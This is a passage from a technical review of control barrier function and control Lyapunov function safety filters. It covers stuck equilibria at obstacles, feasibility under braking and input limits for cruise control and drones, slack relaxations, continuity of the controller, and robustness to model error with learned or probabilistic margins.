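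Reis and colleagues show simulated trajectories with $\epsilon=0.1$. All of them reached the origin, including those that the ordinary program had led to the top of the disc. The method also worked for two systems with nonlinear drift. The proof covers convex obstacles and systems with an independent input for every state variable. Tan and Dimarogonas object that the proof assumes, without showing, that the enlarged program always has a solution.

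If the program's solution varies continuously, the rope argument applies here too, because the rotation starts from the same value for every vehicle. At least one start must therefore still fail, though not by stopping on the obstacle's surface. A start on the vertical axis above the disc is a candidate. There $D=0$, its smallest possible value, so no small motion or rotation changes it to first order. The extra constraint still requires an increase, and the vehicle can satisfy it only by moving away from the obstacle, so it retreats along the axis instead of approaching the target.

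### Reshaping the Lyapunov function

Reis and Aguiar change the shape of $V$ instead of only its orientation. They first apply Tan and Dimarogonas's repair, which leaves only boundary equilibria. The method applies to elliptical obstacles that do not touch each other, a quadratic $V$, and systems that are either linear or driftless with a full set of inputs.

For such machines, finding the boundary equilibria means solving for one unknown, the barrier multiplier $\lambda$. Each value of $\lambda$ gives one candidate state where the forces balance, except for a few values at which the candidate goes to infinity. A candidate is an equilibrium if it lies on the obstacle's surface, so the designer only has to find the positive roots of a polynomial.

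This gives another proof that at least one boundary equilibrium must exist when the system has as many independent inputs as state variables. At $\lambda=0$ the candidate is the target, which lies outside the obstacle. As $\lambda\to\infty$, the candidate approaches the obstacle's centre, so it must cross the surface at some $\lambda$ in between, possibly after going off to infinity on one side and returning from the other.

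For each obstacle, an optimiser looks before operation for the quadratic function closest to the original $V$ that leaves no attracting equilibrium on that obstacle. While the CLF constraint and an obstacle's CBF constraint are both active, the controller gradually changes $V$ towards that obstacle's function, and it changes $V$ back afterwards.

In one simulation, Reis and Aguiar used the system $dx/dt=-2x+u$ with three elliptical obstacles and $V=0.08x_1^2+0.96x_2^2$, whose level curves are long ellipses with sharply curved ends. Two of the obstacles each had a single, repelling equilibrium. The third, centred at $(6,0)$, had three equilibria, with multipliers of about 16, 28 and 42. The one with multiplier 16 was attracting and the other two were repelling. With $V$ fixed, the trajectories ended at the attracting equilibrium. Using a new $V$ with slightly rounder level curves for that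 obstacle removed the attracting equilibrium and one of the repelling ones. All the trajectories tested then reached the origin.

Because the function $V$ changes during the motion, its decrease at each instant no longer proves that the machine is making lasting progress. Reis and Aguiar acknowledge that the method does not rule out endless cycles. If the designer can choose $V$ freely, a round $V$ is often the simpler remedy for round obstacles and a machine like the vehicle in the yard. Not every machine can use a round $V$, because its dynamics may require an elongated one. The robot with position and velocity, for example, needs a $V$ that contains a product of the two.

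### Changing the barrier or the policy

Removing the Lyapunov condition does not help. Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar analyse a filter that contains only barriers and otherwise follows a given controller, as many filters for learned policies do. The boundary condition then becomes

$$f+g\pi=-\lambda_2\,g\,L_gh^\top ,$$

so the system rests wherever policy and drift together push straight into an obstacle. For a vehicle like the one in the yard, the point attracts if the policy's sideways motion on either side leads towards it. A policy that drives straight at a target behind a flat wall meets this description, and the filter then holds the vehicle at the wall for as long as the policy keeps pushing.

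Tuning $\alpha$ does not move the boundary equilibria, because $h=0$ on the obstacle's surface and therefore $\alpha(h)=0$ for every choice of $\alpha$. For the vehicle in the yard, the rate at which a sideways offset grows or shrinks at the surface does not depend on $\alpha$ either. A different $\alpha$ can still change the path the vehicle takes to the surface, and thus whether it comes near an attracting point. The 2025 analysis by Reis and colleagues mentions a method that uses this effect. It predicts how long the machine would be stuck with an ensemble of neural networks, and adjusts $\alpha$ during operation to shorten that time.

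Other researchers reshape the obstacles. Reis and colleagues describe one such method, which maps the state into a "ball world" where even irregular obstacles become balls that move out of the machine's way. In practice this avoids equilibria that attract the machine, but the mapping depends on the shape of each obstacle and may be hard to compute. Another method adds a small disturbance to the constraints of a barrier-only filter to dislodge a stuck machine. Reis and Aguiar warn that this changes the safety constraints, so a machine stuck on the boundary could leave the safe set.

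Disturbing the policy is safer because the hard constraint still applies to its output. But a constant sideways push does not remove the stopping point. Suppose the policy in the yard outputs $(-2,1)$ instead of $(-2,0)$ behind the pillar. With $p=1$, the sideways speed of 1 m/s balances the opposing slide at an offset of $1/21.75$ m, so the equilibrium moves less than 5 cm along the surface. A vehicle stuck at the old point gets away, but one that arrives at the new point stops there. A sideways push that the controller switches on only after the vehicle has stood still for a few seconds avoids this problem, because the controller then responds to the vehicle's history as well as its position.

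## Is there always an input that satisfies the constraints?

If the hard constraints of the joint program contradict one another, the program has no solution and the vehicle gets no command, whereas a vehicle stuck against an obstacle still gets one. Slack on the CLF condition removes only the conflicts that involve that condition. With one valid CBF and unlimited inputs, there are no other conflicts. Others can appear when the motors or brakes have limits, when several barriers act at once, or when $L_gh$ vanishes at a state where the drift lowers $h$ too fast. Zinage and Bakolas point out that, under input limits, even a known CLF and a known CBF do not guarantee an admissible input at every state.

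### A car that cannot brake hard enough

The cruise control study used the barrier $h=D-1.8v$, where $D$ is the distance to the car ahead. If that car travels at $v_l$, and air drag is neglected,

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=v_l-v-1.8\,\frac{dv}{dt}.$$

Suppose the controlled car is travelling at 22 m/s, 39.6 m behind a car travelling at 10 m/s. Its headway is exactly 1.8 seconds, so $h=0$ and the CBF condition requires $dh/dt\ge0$. The car must then brake at $(22-10)/1.8=6.7$ m/s² or more. If its braking is limited to $b=2.45$ m/s², the comfort limit of a quarter of gravitational acceleration, $h$ falls at 7.6 m/s even at maximum braking, so no input within the limit satisfies the condition. Changing the penalty weight $p$ or the function $\alpha$ doesn't help, since $\alpha(0)=0$.

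Ames and colleagues solve this by building the braking distance into the barrier. If the car ahead keeps its speed and the controlled car brakes at its limit from the start, then

$$h(t)=h(0)-7.6\,t+1.2\,t^2 .$$

This is lowest after 3.1 seconds, when it is 11.7 m below its starting value. The car therefore needs a gap of $39.6+11.7=51.3$ m. For a car ahead at constant speed, the new barrier is

$$h_F=D-1.8v-\frac{(v-v_l-1.8b)^2}{2b}$$

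whenever the closing speed $v-v_l$ exceeds $1.8b=4.4$ m/s. At lower closing speeds the brakes can meet the original condition, and $h_F=h$. Under full braking the gap shrinks, but so does the remaining braking distance, and above 4.4 m/s the two effects keep $h_F$ exactly constant. An admissible input thus exists at every state with $h_F\ge0$.

The car ahead may also brake. Ames and colleagues give formulas for this case, and a simpler version of the barrier that requires the headway distance for the initial speed throughout the braking. For 22 m/s behind 10 m/s, their formulas give these minimum gaps:

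| Barrier | Car ahead keeps its speed | Car ahead may brake to a stop at 0.25 g |
|---|---|---|
| Exact braking distance | 51.3 m | 82.3 m |
| Simpler version | 69.0 m | 117.9 m |

With force limits and either barrier, the simulated car braked earlier than before and satisfied both the headway rule and the comfort limits throughout. The exact barrier let it follow more closely. The same idea works for lane keeping, where the barrier subtracts the distance the car needs to stop drifting sideways. Both barriers were derived by hand for one particular machine, and Ames and colleagues leave open how to compute such functions in general.

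### Feasible now and feasible later

A program can have a solution at one moment and none shortly afterwards. Suppose the car is 45 m behind, still at 22 m/s, and uses the original barrier with $\alpha(h)=5h$. The margin is 5.4 m, and the condition permits any acceleration up to 8.3 m/s². But the gap is already below 51.3 m, so no braking within the limit can preserve the headway. If the policy holds 22 m/s, the program will have no solution after about a third of a second.

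Persistent feasibility means that the program has a solution now and at every later moment. This follows if the program has a solution at every state in some set and its solutions keep the state in that set. The force-aware barrier is designed for this purpose.

Checking one moment is easy for one barrier when each actuator has its own limits. Setting every actuator to the end of its range that raises $h$ most gives the largest possible $L_gh\,u$, and the program is feasible exactly when

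$$L_fh+\alpha(h)+\max_u L_gh\,u\ge0 .$$

*Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) uses this structure to test feasibility and compute the input in a finite number of steps. It also covers actuators with limited movement per time step, such as aircraft control surfaces.

*Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) adds an inequality of this kind as a constraint, so that the controller avoids states without a solution. The new constraint must then be checked in the same way. With $\alpha(h)=0.5h$, it requires a margin of 15.2 m when the car is travelling at 22 m/s. At that margin, the left side of the inequality still falls at 1.3 m/s² under full braking, so the car cannot satisfy the new constraint. With $\alpha(h)=0.3h$, the car can satisfy it at this closing speed, but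 needs a gap of 65 m. The force-aware barrier achieves the same with a gap of 51.3 m because it uses the exact braking distance.

### Several barriers at once

The vehicle in the yard can satisfy all the barrier conditions at once for any number of fixed pillars by using its wheels to cancel the creep. It then stands still, and every $h_i$ stays constant. Reis and colleagues list three conditions, any one of which makes the joint program feasible: the system has no drift, there is only one barrier, or several barriers satisfy a matrix condition. The matrix condition holds, for instance, whenever the vectors $L_gh_i$ are linearly independent, which is possible for at most two barriers at a time on a machine with two inputs. All three conditions assume unlimited inputs.

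Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, prove compatibility for the common case where each of several quantities must stay between a lower and an upper limit. For example, a drone may have to fly between a floor and a ceiling. The floor condition puts a lower bound on a certain combination of the inputs, and the ceiling condition puts an upper bound on the same combination. If both conditions use the same gains, the upper bound exceeds the lower one by a positive constant times the height of the room, regardless of the drone's state. The result extends to as many quantities as there are inputs, provided that the inputs can steer each quantity independently of the others. The quadratic program is then always feasible and its solution is locally Lipschitz. Cohen and colleagues state that their results do not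 account for input limits, so a drone that is falling fast may still need more thrust than its motors can produce.

Input limits can make two barrier conditions conflict even when each can be satisfied alone. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, simulate a drone that must stay within 500 m of two radio stations, which are 200 m apart. It can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² along each axis, and the controller updates every half second. At 450 m from both stations, flying away at 20.45 m/s, the drone has a comfortable margin, and the program lets it accelerate further. At the next update, the two barrier conditions each require about 2.14 m/s² towards their station. The drone can reach 2.39 m/s² towards one station by braking and swerving towards it, but the swerve reduces its acceleration towards the other. The most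 it can achieve towards both at once is 1.95 m/s².

Yang and He measure the danger by the joint-feasibility margin, the largest amount by which some admissible input can satisfy all the constraints at once:

$$\gamma^\star=\max_{u}\ \min_\ell\ \bigl(c_\ell^\top u-\beta_\ell\bigr),$$

where $c_\ell^\top u\ge\beta_\ell$ are the barrier conditions. A solution exists exactly when $\gamma^\star\ge0$. In the example it drops from 12.0 to $-0.19$ m/s² in a single step. Their controller predicts the margin one step ahead for nine inputs, ranging from the ordinary command to the input with the largest current margin. It picks the one closest to the ordinary command that keeps the predicted margin above a threshold. Here that choice leaves a margin of 1.46 m/s².

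Another test used four drones that had to form a radio chain to a ship. In an easier version of the task, the ordinary program and the new controller behaved identically and completed all 20 runs. With the ship farther out, the ordinary program became infeasible after about 32 seconds in every run. The new controller intervened about 1.5 seconds earlier and completed all 20. The runs differed only by up to 2 m in each starting coordinate and 0.2 m/s in each velocity component, so they amount to one scenario repeated with small changes. Looking one step ahead also doesn't prove that later steps stay feasible.

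### Exact conditions for linear systems

For linear systems $dx/dt=Ax+Bu$, the designer can determine exactly which states have a valid input before the machine runs. If every barrier has the form $h=a^\top x-b$, each condition sets an upper or lower bound on one fixed combination of the inputs. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, group the barriers that bound the same combination. A group has a solution exactly when its largest lower bound does not exceed its smallest upper bound, counting the actuator limits as bounds. If the combinations are independent and the actuators limit each one separately, the designer can check each group on its own, and the states with a valid input are exactly those that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities.

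The list also settles whether a higher barrier gain would help, where the gain is the slope $\gamma$ of a linear $\alpha(h)=\gamma h$. For one gain shared by all barriers, each inequality has the form

$$a(x)+\gamma\,s(x)\ge0,\qquad s(x)\ge0 .$$

On a bounded region with flat sides, checking the corners is enough. If $s=0$ and $a<0$ at some corner, no gain is large enough. Otherwise, the smallest sufficient gain is the largest value of $-a/s$ among the corners where $s>0$. If that value is not positive, any positive gain works. The car at 39.6 m has $s=0$ and $a=-7.6$, so no gain is large enough there.

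In one example, a cart has position $x_1$, velocity $x_2$ and an acceleration input $u$ between $-2$ and 2. There are five barriers, one of which is $h=x_1+x_2+1$. The state $(2,-2.8)$ satisfies all five, with $h=0.2$. With a gain of 1, the condition for this barrier is $-2.8+u+0.2\ge0$, which requires $u\ge2.6$ and so exceeds the input limit. A gain of 4 lowers the requirement to $u\ge2$, which is just within the limit. But the state $(2,-3)$ also satisfies all five barriers, and because $h=0$ there, it requires $u\ge3$ for every gain.

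Mousavi and colleagues remove such states by making the cart approach its position limits more slowly. Each position limit needs a high-order CBF with two gains, and halving the first gain excludes both states above. The permitted positions stay the same, but the cart can no longer start at some combinations of position and velocity. With a common final gain of at least $7/19\approx0.37$, the program has a solution at every remaining state. If the policy is also globally Lipschitz and the cost weights suit the constraint directions, the program stays feasible for all time.

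They also applied the method to a simulated aircraft with two control inputs and limits on roll rate, sideslip and sideways load. A filter that enforced only the first two limits let the load reach 0.00975 g, above its limit of 0.008 g. Sideslip and load depend on the same combination of inputs, so the new filter could also include the third limit, and the load peaked at 0.0077 g. The simulation used a nonlinear model, but the proof covers only the linear model used in the design.

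### Where the input has no effect on the barrier

Where $L_gh=0$, even an unlimited input cannot change $\dot h$. The CBF condition then reduces to $L_fh+\alpha(h)\ge0$, which the drift must satisfy alone. If a function violates this inequality at such a state in the safe set, it is not a valid CBF.

Mousavi and colleagues analyse this for linear systems that must stay outside an ellipsoid, with $h=(x-x_c)^\top P(x-x_c)-\rho$. They derive an exact test, a matrix inequality that does not involve the gain. If the program is feasible throughout the safe set for one positive gain, it is feasible for all of them, so raising the gain cannot fix a program that fails this test.

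This is because, if the drift does not lower $h$ at any boundary state where $L_gh=0$, the symmetry of the ellipsoid means it does not lower $h$ at such states farther out either. So a failure anywhere implies a failure on the boundary, where $\alpha(h)=0$.

One of their examples is a cart with unlimited force and $h=x_1^2-x_1x_2+x_2^2-1$, which passes the test. Changing the sign of the middle term makes it fail. At the state $(1.155,-0.577)$, the new function has $h=0$ and $L_gh=x_1+2x_2=0$, so the input cannot stop the drift from lowering $h$ at 1 per second. A higher gain shortens the line of states where no input satisfies the constraint, but this state stays on it, so the designer has to change the shape of the forbidden region.

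### Putting slack on the barrier

A program with slack on the barrier as well as on the CLF always has a solution, provided that the input limits do not contradict one another. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the condition

$$L_fh+L_gh\,u+\kappa h\ge-\nu,\qquad \nu\ge0,$$

with a quadratic penalty on $\nu$. A lower penalty allows more aggressive driving and a higher one more cautious driving. If the slack never exceeds $\bar\nu$ and the state starts in the safe set, this condition only guarantees $h\ge-\bar\nu/\kappa$.

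For the car at 39.6 m, the consequences are moderate. If the penalty is high enough to make the car brake fully, its headway drops from 1.8 to about 0.9 seconds and the gap shrinks to about 10 m, without a collision. A fallback that brakes fully whenever the program has no solution would do the same here, but with slack the designer does not have to write such a fallback for each barrier.

A quadratic penalty on the slack also allows violations of barrier constraints that could be satisfied. Suppose the policy in the yard keeps driving the vehicle at the pillar with the output $(-2,0)$. The hard barrier stops the vehicle at the surface. With slack on the barrier and a penalty weight of 100, the vehicle comes to rest 3 cm inside the pillar's circle, even though the program without slack always had a solution. A linear penalty with a large enough weight avoids this, as it does for the CLF.

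*V-OCBF* (2025) allows slack, with a quadratic penalty, on a barrier learned from recorded data. It reports that the slack stayed close to zero in its experiments because training had taken the input limits into account. Handling the limits in training is sensible, but the experiments are evidence only about the states they visited, not a proof. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) also allows slack on learned barriers and keeps the physical input limits hard. Its program chooses how fast each input changes, and a separate constraint slows the change as the input nears its limit, so no amount of slack can push the input past it.

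*Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) relaxes the barrier condition by multiplying the barrier term by a factor $\omega$, normally 1, which the program may lower towards zero when no input satisfies the full condition. The safe set remains forward invariant because the product never becomes negative. Like a change of gain, this relaxation can help a machine that still has some margin, but not the car at 39.6 m, which will break the headway rule whatever it does.

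### Combining the barriers into one

Several constraints can contradict one another, so Rabiee and Hoagg (2024), in *A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints*, merge all the barriers into a single constraint. They do this with the smooth approximation of the minimum that Zinage and Bakolas also use. To include the input limits, they make the input part of the controller's own state, and the program chooses a new quantity that determines how this state changes. A limit on braking force, for example, becomes a limit on a state, which a barrier can enforce like any other. The controller is an explicit formula that needs no solver. In simulation, it kept a wheeled robot within its position, speed and input limits.

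The formula depends on a sharpness parameter $\rho$. With $\rho=10$ per metre, the safe set excludes the whole of a 10 cm gap between two walls. A larger $\rho$ excludes less space but makes the gradient change abruptly where one barrier takes over from another.

Merging barriers also doesn't always remove the conflict between them. The gradient of the combined barrier is a weighted average of the individual gradients, so $L_gh$ can be zero where two barriers push the input in opposite directions. Rabiee and Hoagg's proof requires that this never happen on the boundary of the combined safe set unless the drift alone raises $h$ there. This requirement is easier to meet because their barrier only has to satisfy a condition on that boundary, but the designer still has to verify it.

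### Planning as far as a safe set

A barrier for a car with limited brakes has to account for the whole braking manoeuvre in one formula. A controller can instead compute the manoeuvre as it drives. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, describe a predictive safety filter for learned policies that plans $N$ steps ahead. It looks for a sequence of inputs such that

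- the first input is as close as possible to the policy's output,
- all planned inputs and states satisfy their limits,
- the last state lies in a terminal set in which a known backup controller can hold the system for ever.

The machine carries out the first input of the plan and then plans again. If the model is exact, the terminal set gives persistent feasibility, meaning that once the filter has a solution, it has one at every later step. This is because the rest of the old plan is still valid at the next step, and one more input from the backup controller keeps its last state in the terminal set. The filter can always fall back on this extended plan.

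For the car, a suitable terminal set contains the states in which it drives no faster than the car ahead and has at least 1.8 seconds of headway. Slowing from 22 to 10 m/s takes 4.9 seconds at the comfort limit, so the planning horizon must be at least that long. The filter then accepts any gap above about 51.3 m, and $h_F$ doesn't have to be derived. With a three-second horizon, it would reject a car at 22 m/s even 150 m behind, because no plan could reach the terminal set in time. A larger terminal set permits a shorter horizon but is harder to find.

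An unexpected disturbance can still push the system to a state from which no plan satisfies the constraints. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore add slack to the state constraints and keep the input limits hard. Before filtering the policy's output, the controller solves a separate problem to find the smallest total slack that makes a plan feasible. Slack alone may not bring the state back, so they also tighten the state constraints slightly more at each step of the plan and use a CBF to define the terminal set. They prove that, with a large enough weight on the terminal slack, the minimum total slack is itself a discrete-time CBF. From any state where this total is below a certain level, the system converges back to the states that need no slack.

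This guarantee is stronger than that of ordinary barrier slack, and the method does not require a control-affine system. But at every step the computer has to solve two optimisation problems over the whole horizon, and these are usually nonlinear. For machines that cannot compute the minimum total slack in time, Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest approximating it with a neural network. For a machine whose braking distance is easy to compute, a force-aware barrier needs less computation.

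### Feasible programs whose inputs jump

Even if a solution exists at every state, it may not vary continuously with the state. One example is $dx/dt=u$ with $V=\tfrac12x^2$ and a policy that always outputs 1. With $c=2$ and no slack, the CLF condition is $xu\le-x^2$. Just to the left of the target, the policy moves the state toward it, and the program returns 1. Just to the right, the program returns $-x$, which is almost zero. At the target, the condition allows every input, so the program returns 1.

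The program has a solution everywhere, but its output jumps at $x=0$. Theorems that assume a Lipschitz controller therefore do not apply, and the equation of motion has no ordinary solution that starts there. A little noise in a position sensor would make the input flicker between 1 and almost 0. *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers* (2023) lists avoiding such chattering as a practical reason to want continuity. It cites a theorem that ensures continuity under several assumptions, including Slater's condition, which requires an input that satisfies every constraint strictly. At $x=0$ the constraint becomes $0\le0$ for every input, so Slater's condition fails.

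Slack removes the jump. With $p=100$, the output falls smoothly from 1 at the target to about $-0.2$ at $x=0.3$, but the system rests at $x=0.22$ instead of zero. Designers face this trade-off when they delete $\delta$ from the joint program.

Mestres and Cortés (2022), in *Optimization-Based Safe Stabilizing Feedback With Guaranteed Region of Attraction*, instead move the CLF condition into the cost. With a learned policy, the program minimises

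$$\tfrac12\|u-\pi(x)\|^2+\frac1\varepsilon\,L_gV\,u$$

subject to the CBF condition alone. Where the barrier is inactive, the solution is $u=\pi-L_gV^\top/\varepsilon$, and otherwise it is the nearest input to this one that satisfies the CBF condition. With one valid CBF and no input limits, the program is always feasible, and Mestres and Cortés prove that the controller is Lipschitz, apart from a condition on $L_gh$ at the target. In the example, the system rests at $x=\varepsilon$. The drawback for a learned policy is that the push towards the target never switches off. At $x=-1$, where the policy already drives towards the target at an acceptable speed, $\varepsilon=0.1$ raises the input from 1 to 11.

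Input limits can also make the controller discontinuous. Ames and colleagues state that their proof of Lipschitz continuity does not cover the quadratic program with force limits, even though that program has a solution at every state in the force-aware safe set. Several later designs restore Lipschitz continuity. The linear-system filter by Mousavi and colleagues is Lipschitz because it only clips combinations of the inputs to bounds that vary continuously. *Reformulations of Quadratic Programs for Lipschitz Continuity* (2025) replaces the quadratic program with a second-order cone program, a related convex problem with curved constraints. Its solution is locally Lipschitz without special assumptions about the constraint matrices.

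On a real machine, the computer also holds each input constant until its next update. *Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions* (2025) points out that inputs computed step by step may change abruptly. Its filtered barriers limit how much the input changes, although small steps between updates remain.

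## Do the guarantees survive a learned, disturbed or attacked model?

The program needs $f$ and $g$ to compute $L_fV$, $L_gV$, $L_fh$ and $L_gh$, so a wrong model makes it enforce the wrong inequalities. Suppose the machine really moves according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=f(x)+g(x)\,u+d,$$

where $d$ is everything the model leaves out, such as wind or a steeper slope. The true rates of change are then

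$$\frac{dV}{dt}=L_fV+L_gV\,u+\nabla V\cdot d,\qquad \frac{dh}{dt}=L_fh+L_gh\,u+\nabla h\cdot d .$$

The program leaves out the last term in each. In the yard, let the unmodelled motion be at most $D=0.2$ m/s in any direction. If this motion pushes the vehicle straight at the pillar, an input that just meets the CBF condition gives $dh/dt=-0.5h-0.2$, and the vehicle settles 40 cm inside the pillar's circle. If the motion pushes the vehicle away from the bay, an input that just meets the CLF condition leaves the vehicle 80 cm short of the edge.

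A designer who knows $D$ can guard against the worst direction of $d$ by adding a margin to each condition:

$$L_fV+L_gV\,u+cV+\|\nabla V\|D\le0,\qquad L_fh+L_gh\,u+\alpha(h)\ge\|\nabla h\|D .$$

The margins shrink the set of admissible inputs. At $(9,0)$ the original conditions allow $-3\le u_1\le-2.5$. With margins for $D=0.2$, the conditions allow only $-2.8\le u_1\le-2.7$, and above $D=0.25$ they conflict. The barrier margin also adds clearance around the pillar, so a policy that drives at it stops 40 cm away even without a disturbance.

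An error in $g$ is harder to guard against because it grows with the input, so using a larger input to outweigh the error also increases it. If the wheel speed can differ from the command by up to 20 per cent, a command of 3 m/s carries an error of up to 0.6 m/s.

A model error can even stop $h$ from being a CBF. The force-aware barrier for cruise control assumed braking at 2.45 m/s² and required a gap of 51.3 m at 22 m/s behind a car travelling at 10 m/s. If a wet road limits braking to 2 m/s², the car needs 57.2 m, and no margin in the program can make up for the missing braking force. More generally, the review *Physical AI* notes that no controller is robust to unspecified errors of any size, and calls it too broad to claim that a learned certificate makes a neural controller unconditionally stable.

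### Fixed margins against a known bound

*Safe Unicycle Navigation Among Multiple Obstacles Under Bounded Disturbances* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed margins for a robot that drives forwards at speed $v$ and turns at rate $\omega$ while an unknown disturbance of up to 0.1 m/s shifts its position. Each obstacle has its own hard barrier condition, whose margin applies in full at the obstacle's boundary and fades smoothly with distance. The invariance proof needs the margin only at the boundary.

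The CLF condition has slack and no margin, so the disturbance limits how close to the goal the proof can bring the robot. If the slack dies out, the robot ends up within

$$r^*=\frac{2D\sqrt{k_y}}{\eta}$$

of the goal, where $\eta$ is the convergence rate and $k_y$ is the weight on sideways error in $V$. With the simulation's values, $\eta=0.5$ and $k_y=4$, this radius is 0.8 m.

Singh and colleagues also give an exact feasibility test for each state. Turning on the spot does not change the distance to an obstacle, so the barrier conditions restrict only $v$. An obstacle ahead sets an upper limit on $v$, and an obstacle behind sets a lower one. The program has a solution exactly when the largest lower limit does not exceed the smallest upper limit, including the robot's own speed limits. If an obstacle is exactly to one side, $v$ does not affect the distance at that instant, so the obstacle's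 barrier condition must hold regardless of $v$. With the simulation's numbers, that condition fails within about 9 cm of the boundary. The robot would have to turn before it could move away, and the disturbance could push it into the obstacle first.

The test covers one state at a time and does not show that the program stays feasible along the path. In 50 simulated trials with random disturbances, the robot never violated a barrier when the margins were used. Without them, it violated a barrier in about 30 per cent of trials.

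Margins can close a gap that is physically open. Between two obstacles, the disturbance may push the robot towards either, and in a narrow gap the two margins together require it to move away from both. For obstacles with effective radii $r_1$ and $r_2$ and a barrier gain $\gamma$, the robot can pass only if the centres are at least

$$\frac12\left(\kappa+\sqrt{\kappa^2+4(r_1+r_2)^2}\right),\qquad \kappa=\frac{4D}{\gamma},$$

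apart. For $r_1=r_2=0.9$ m and $\gamma=1.2$ this is 1.974 m, about 17 cm more than the sum of the radii.

This design uses learning in two places but does not learn the disturbance model. One network supplies the reference input in the program's objective, as a learned policy usually does, so it does not affect the safety proof. In a corridor between two obstacles, this network cut the average time to the goal from 13.3 to 8.5 seconds.

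The other network rotates the goal direction that the CLF uses, which lets the robot turn away from a closed gap. With the two obstacle centres 1.90 m apart, the robot without learning stalled in front of the gap in all 50 trials. With the rotated goal, it drove around both obstacles and arrived in all 50 trials for each of two training runs. Singh and colleagues note that they have no proof of arrival here, since $V$ now refers to a moving goal, and that the tests used the same obstacle layout as the training.

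### Learning the error terms

A fixed bound on the model error $d$ has to cover the worst case everywhere, even where the model is accurate. Learning the error could avoid this. The error enters the program only through $\nabla V\cdot d$ and $\nabla h\cdot d$, so only these two scalars have to be learned, however many state variables the system has. For a control-affine system, each has the form $a(x)+b(x)u$, so adding an estimate of that form keeps the constraint linear in $u$.

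*Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (Choi, Castañeda and colleagues, 2020) trains a network to output $a$ and $b$ for every constraint. During training, the program controls the robot using the current estimates, and the actual rate of change of $V$ is computed from successive measurements. The reward decreases as the squared difference between the actual and estimated rates grows. The network learns the terms for the barriers and the foot's friction limits in the same way. The CLF constraint keeps its slack, and no constraint includes a margin for the error that remains after training.

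The tests simulated RABBIT, a five-link, two-legged robot, with true masses and inertias twice those in the model. On flat ground, the learned version walked steadily, while the uncorrected program and an adaptive CLF controller both failed. On randomly spaced stepping stones, the learned version placed its foot correctly on all 20 stones and stayed within the friction limit. The uncorrected program missed a stone after an average of 5.6 steps over ten runs.

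Choi and colleagues then tested the network on an error it had not trained on, by adding weight to the torso of a robot whose masses otherwise matched the model. On the stones, the robot kept within its limits for added weights from 43 to 72 kg, or 134 to 225 per cent of its own mass. The range has a lower end, which suggests the network had learned a correction for a heavy robot that is wrong for one only slightly heavier than the model.

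The training also needs an original controller that does not fail immediately. When the true masses were 0.7 times those in the model, the uncorrected robot fell after one step, but training still succeeded. At 0.5 times, the uncorrected robot failed after 0.06 seconds, which was too soon to collect useful data, and training failed. The method has no proof of safety or convergence. It assumes that the $V$ designed for the model is also a CLF for the real robot. The program may also be infeasible, although Choi and colleagues observed infeasibility far less often after training.

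### Probabilistic margins and the data they need

Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, estimate the error term in each condition with a Gaussian process and base the margin on its uncertainty. With $\mu_h$ for the estimated error in $dh/dt$ and $\sigma_h$ for its standard deviation, the barrier condition becomes

$$L_fh+L_gh\,u+\mu_h(x,u)-k\,\sigma_h(x,u)+\alpha(h)\ge0,$$

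where $L_fh$ and $L_gh$ come from the model. The CLF condition adds $\mu_V+k\sigma_V$ in the same way and keeps its slack. The factor $k$ is large enough that, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, the true errors stay within $k$ standard deviations at all states and inputs considered, however much data the controller has collected.

Because $\sigma_h$ grows with the input, the constraint is no longer linear, and the quadratic program becomes a second-order cone program. This program can be infeasible even with one valid barrier and unlimited inputs. For a machine with one input, let $w$ be the estimate of $L_gh$ and $s$ the standard deviation of that estimate. If $|w|>ks$, a strong enough input always satisfies the condition. In cruise control with acceleration as the input, $w=-1.8$. If $ks=0.9$, each m/s² of braking adds at least 0.9 m/s to $dh/dt$, with the confidence set by $k$. If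 $ks=2$, braking harder adds more uncertainty than expected benefit.

With several inputs, $w$ is a vector and a matrix $S$ replaces $s^2$. A strong enough input exists in some direction if the smallest eigenvalue of $k^2S-ww^\top$ is negative. The controller can check this eigenvalue before it solves the program.

Ordinary driving does not supply the data this test needs. A car that accelerates towards its target speed collects data on its response to the throttle but hardly any on its response to the brakes. If it then closes in on a slower car, the controller may find no braking command that is safe with the required probability. Castañeda and colleagues prevent this by monitoring the eigenvalue. When it rises to a threshold just below zero, the controller briefly applies an input in the safe direction, here braking, and adds the measured response to its data. The controller also records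 measurements at regular intervals.

Castañeda and colleagues prove that the safe set is forward invariant with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. The proof requires a safe direction at the start, either from the model or from a few initial measurements, and a function $h$ that is a valid CBF for the real machine. Because $k$ depends on how complicated the error function can be, the designer must also know a bound on that, which is less direct than a limit on $d$. The proof also assumes unlimited inputs, and safety may require a very strong one. The paper proves nothing about convergence.

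In simulation, a car with the wrong mass and rolling resistance in its model tried to reach 24 m/s behind a car travelling at 14 m/s. It started with no data and kept its headway above 1.8 seconds by braking occasionally to collect measurements while the other car was still far away. Without these measurements, the optimization program became infeasible when the barrier took effect, and the car broke the headway rule. The car also broke the rule when it used the ordinary program with the wrong model. A car that started with suitable data from earlier driving didn't need the extra braking.

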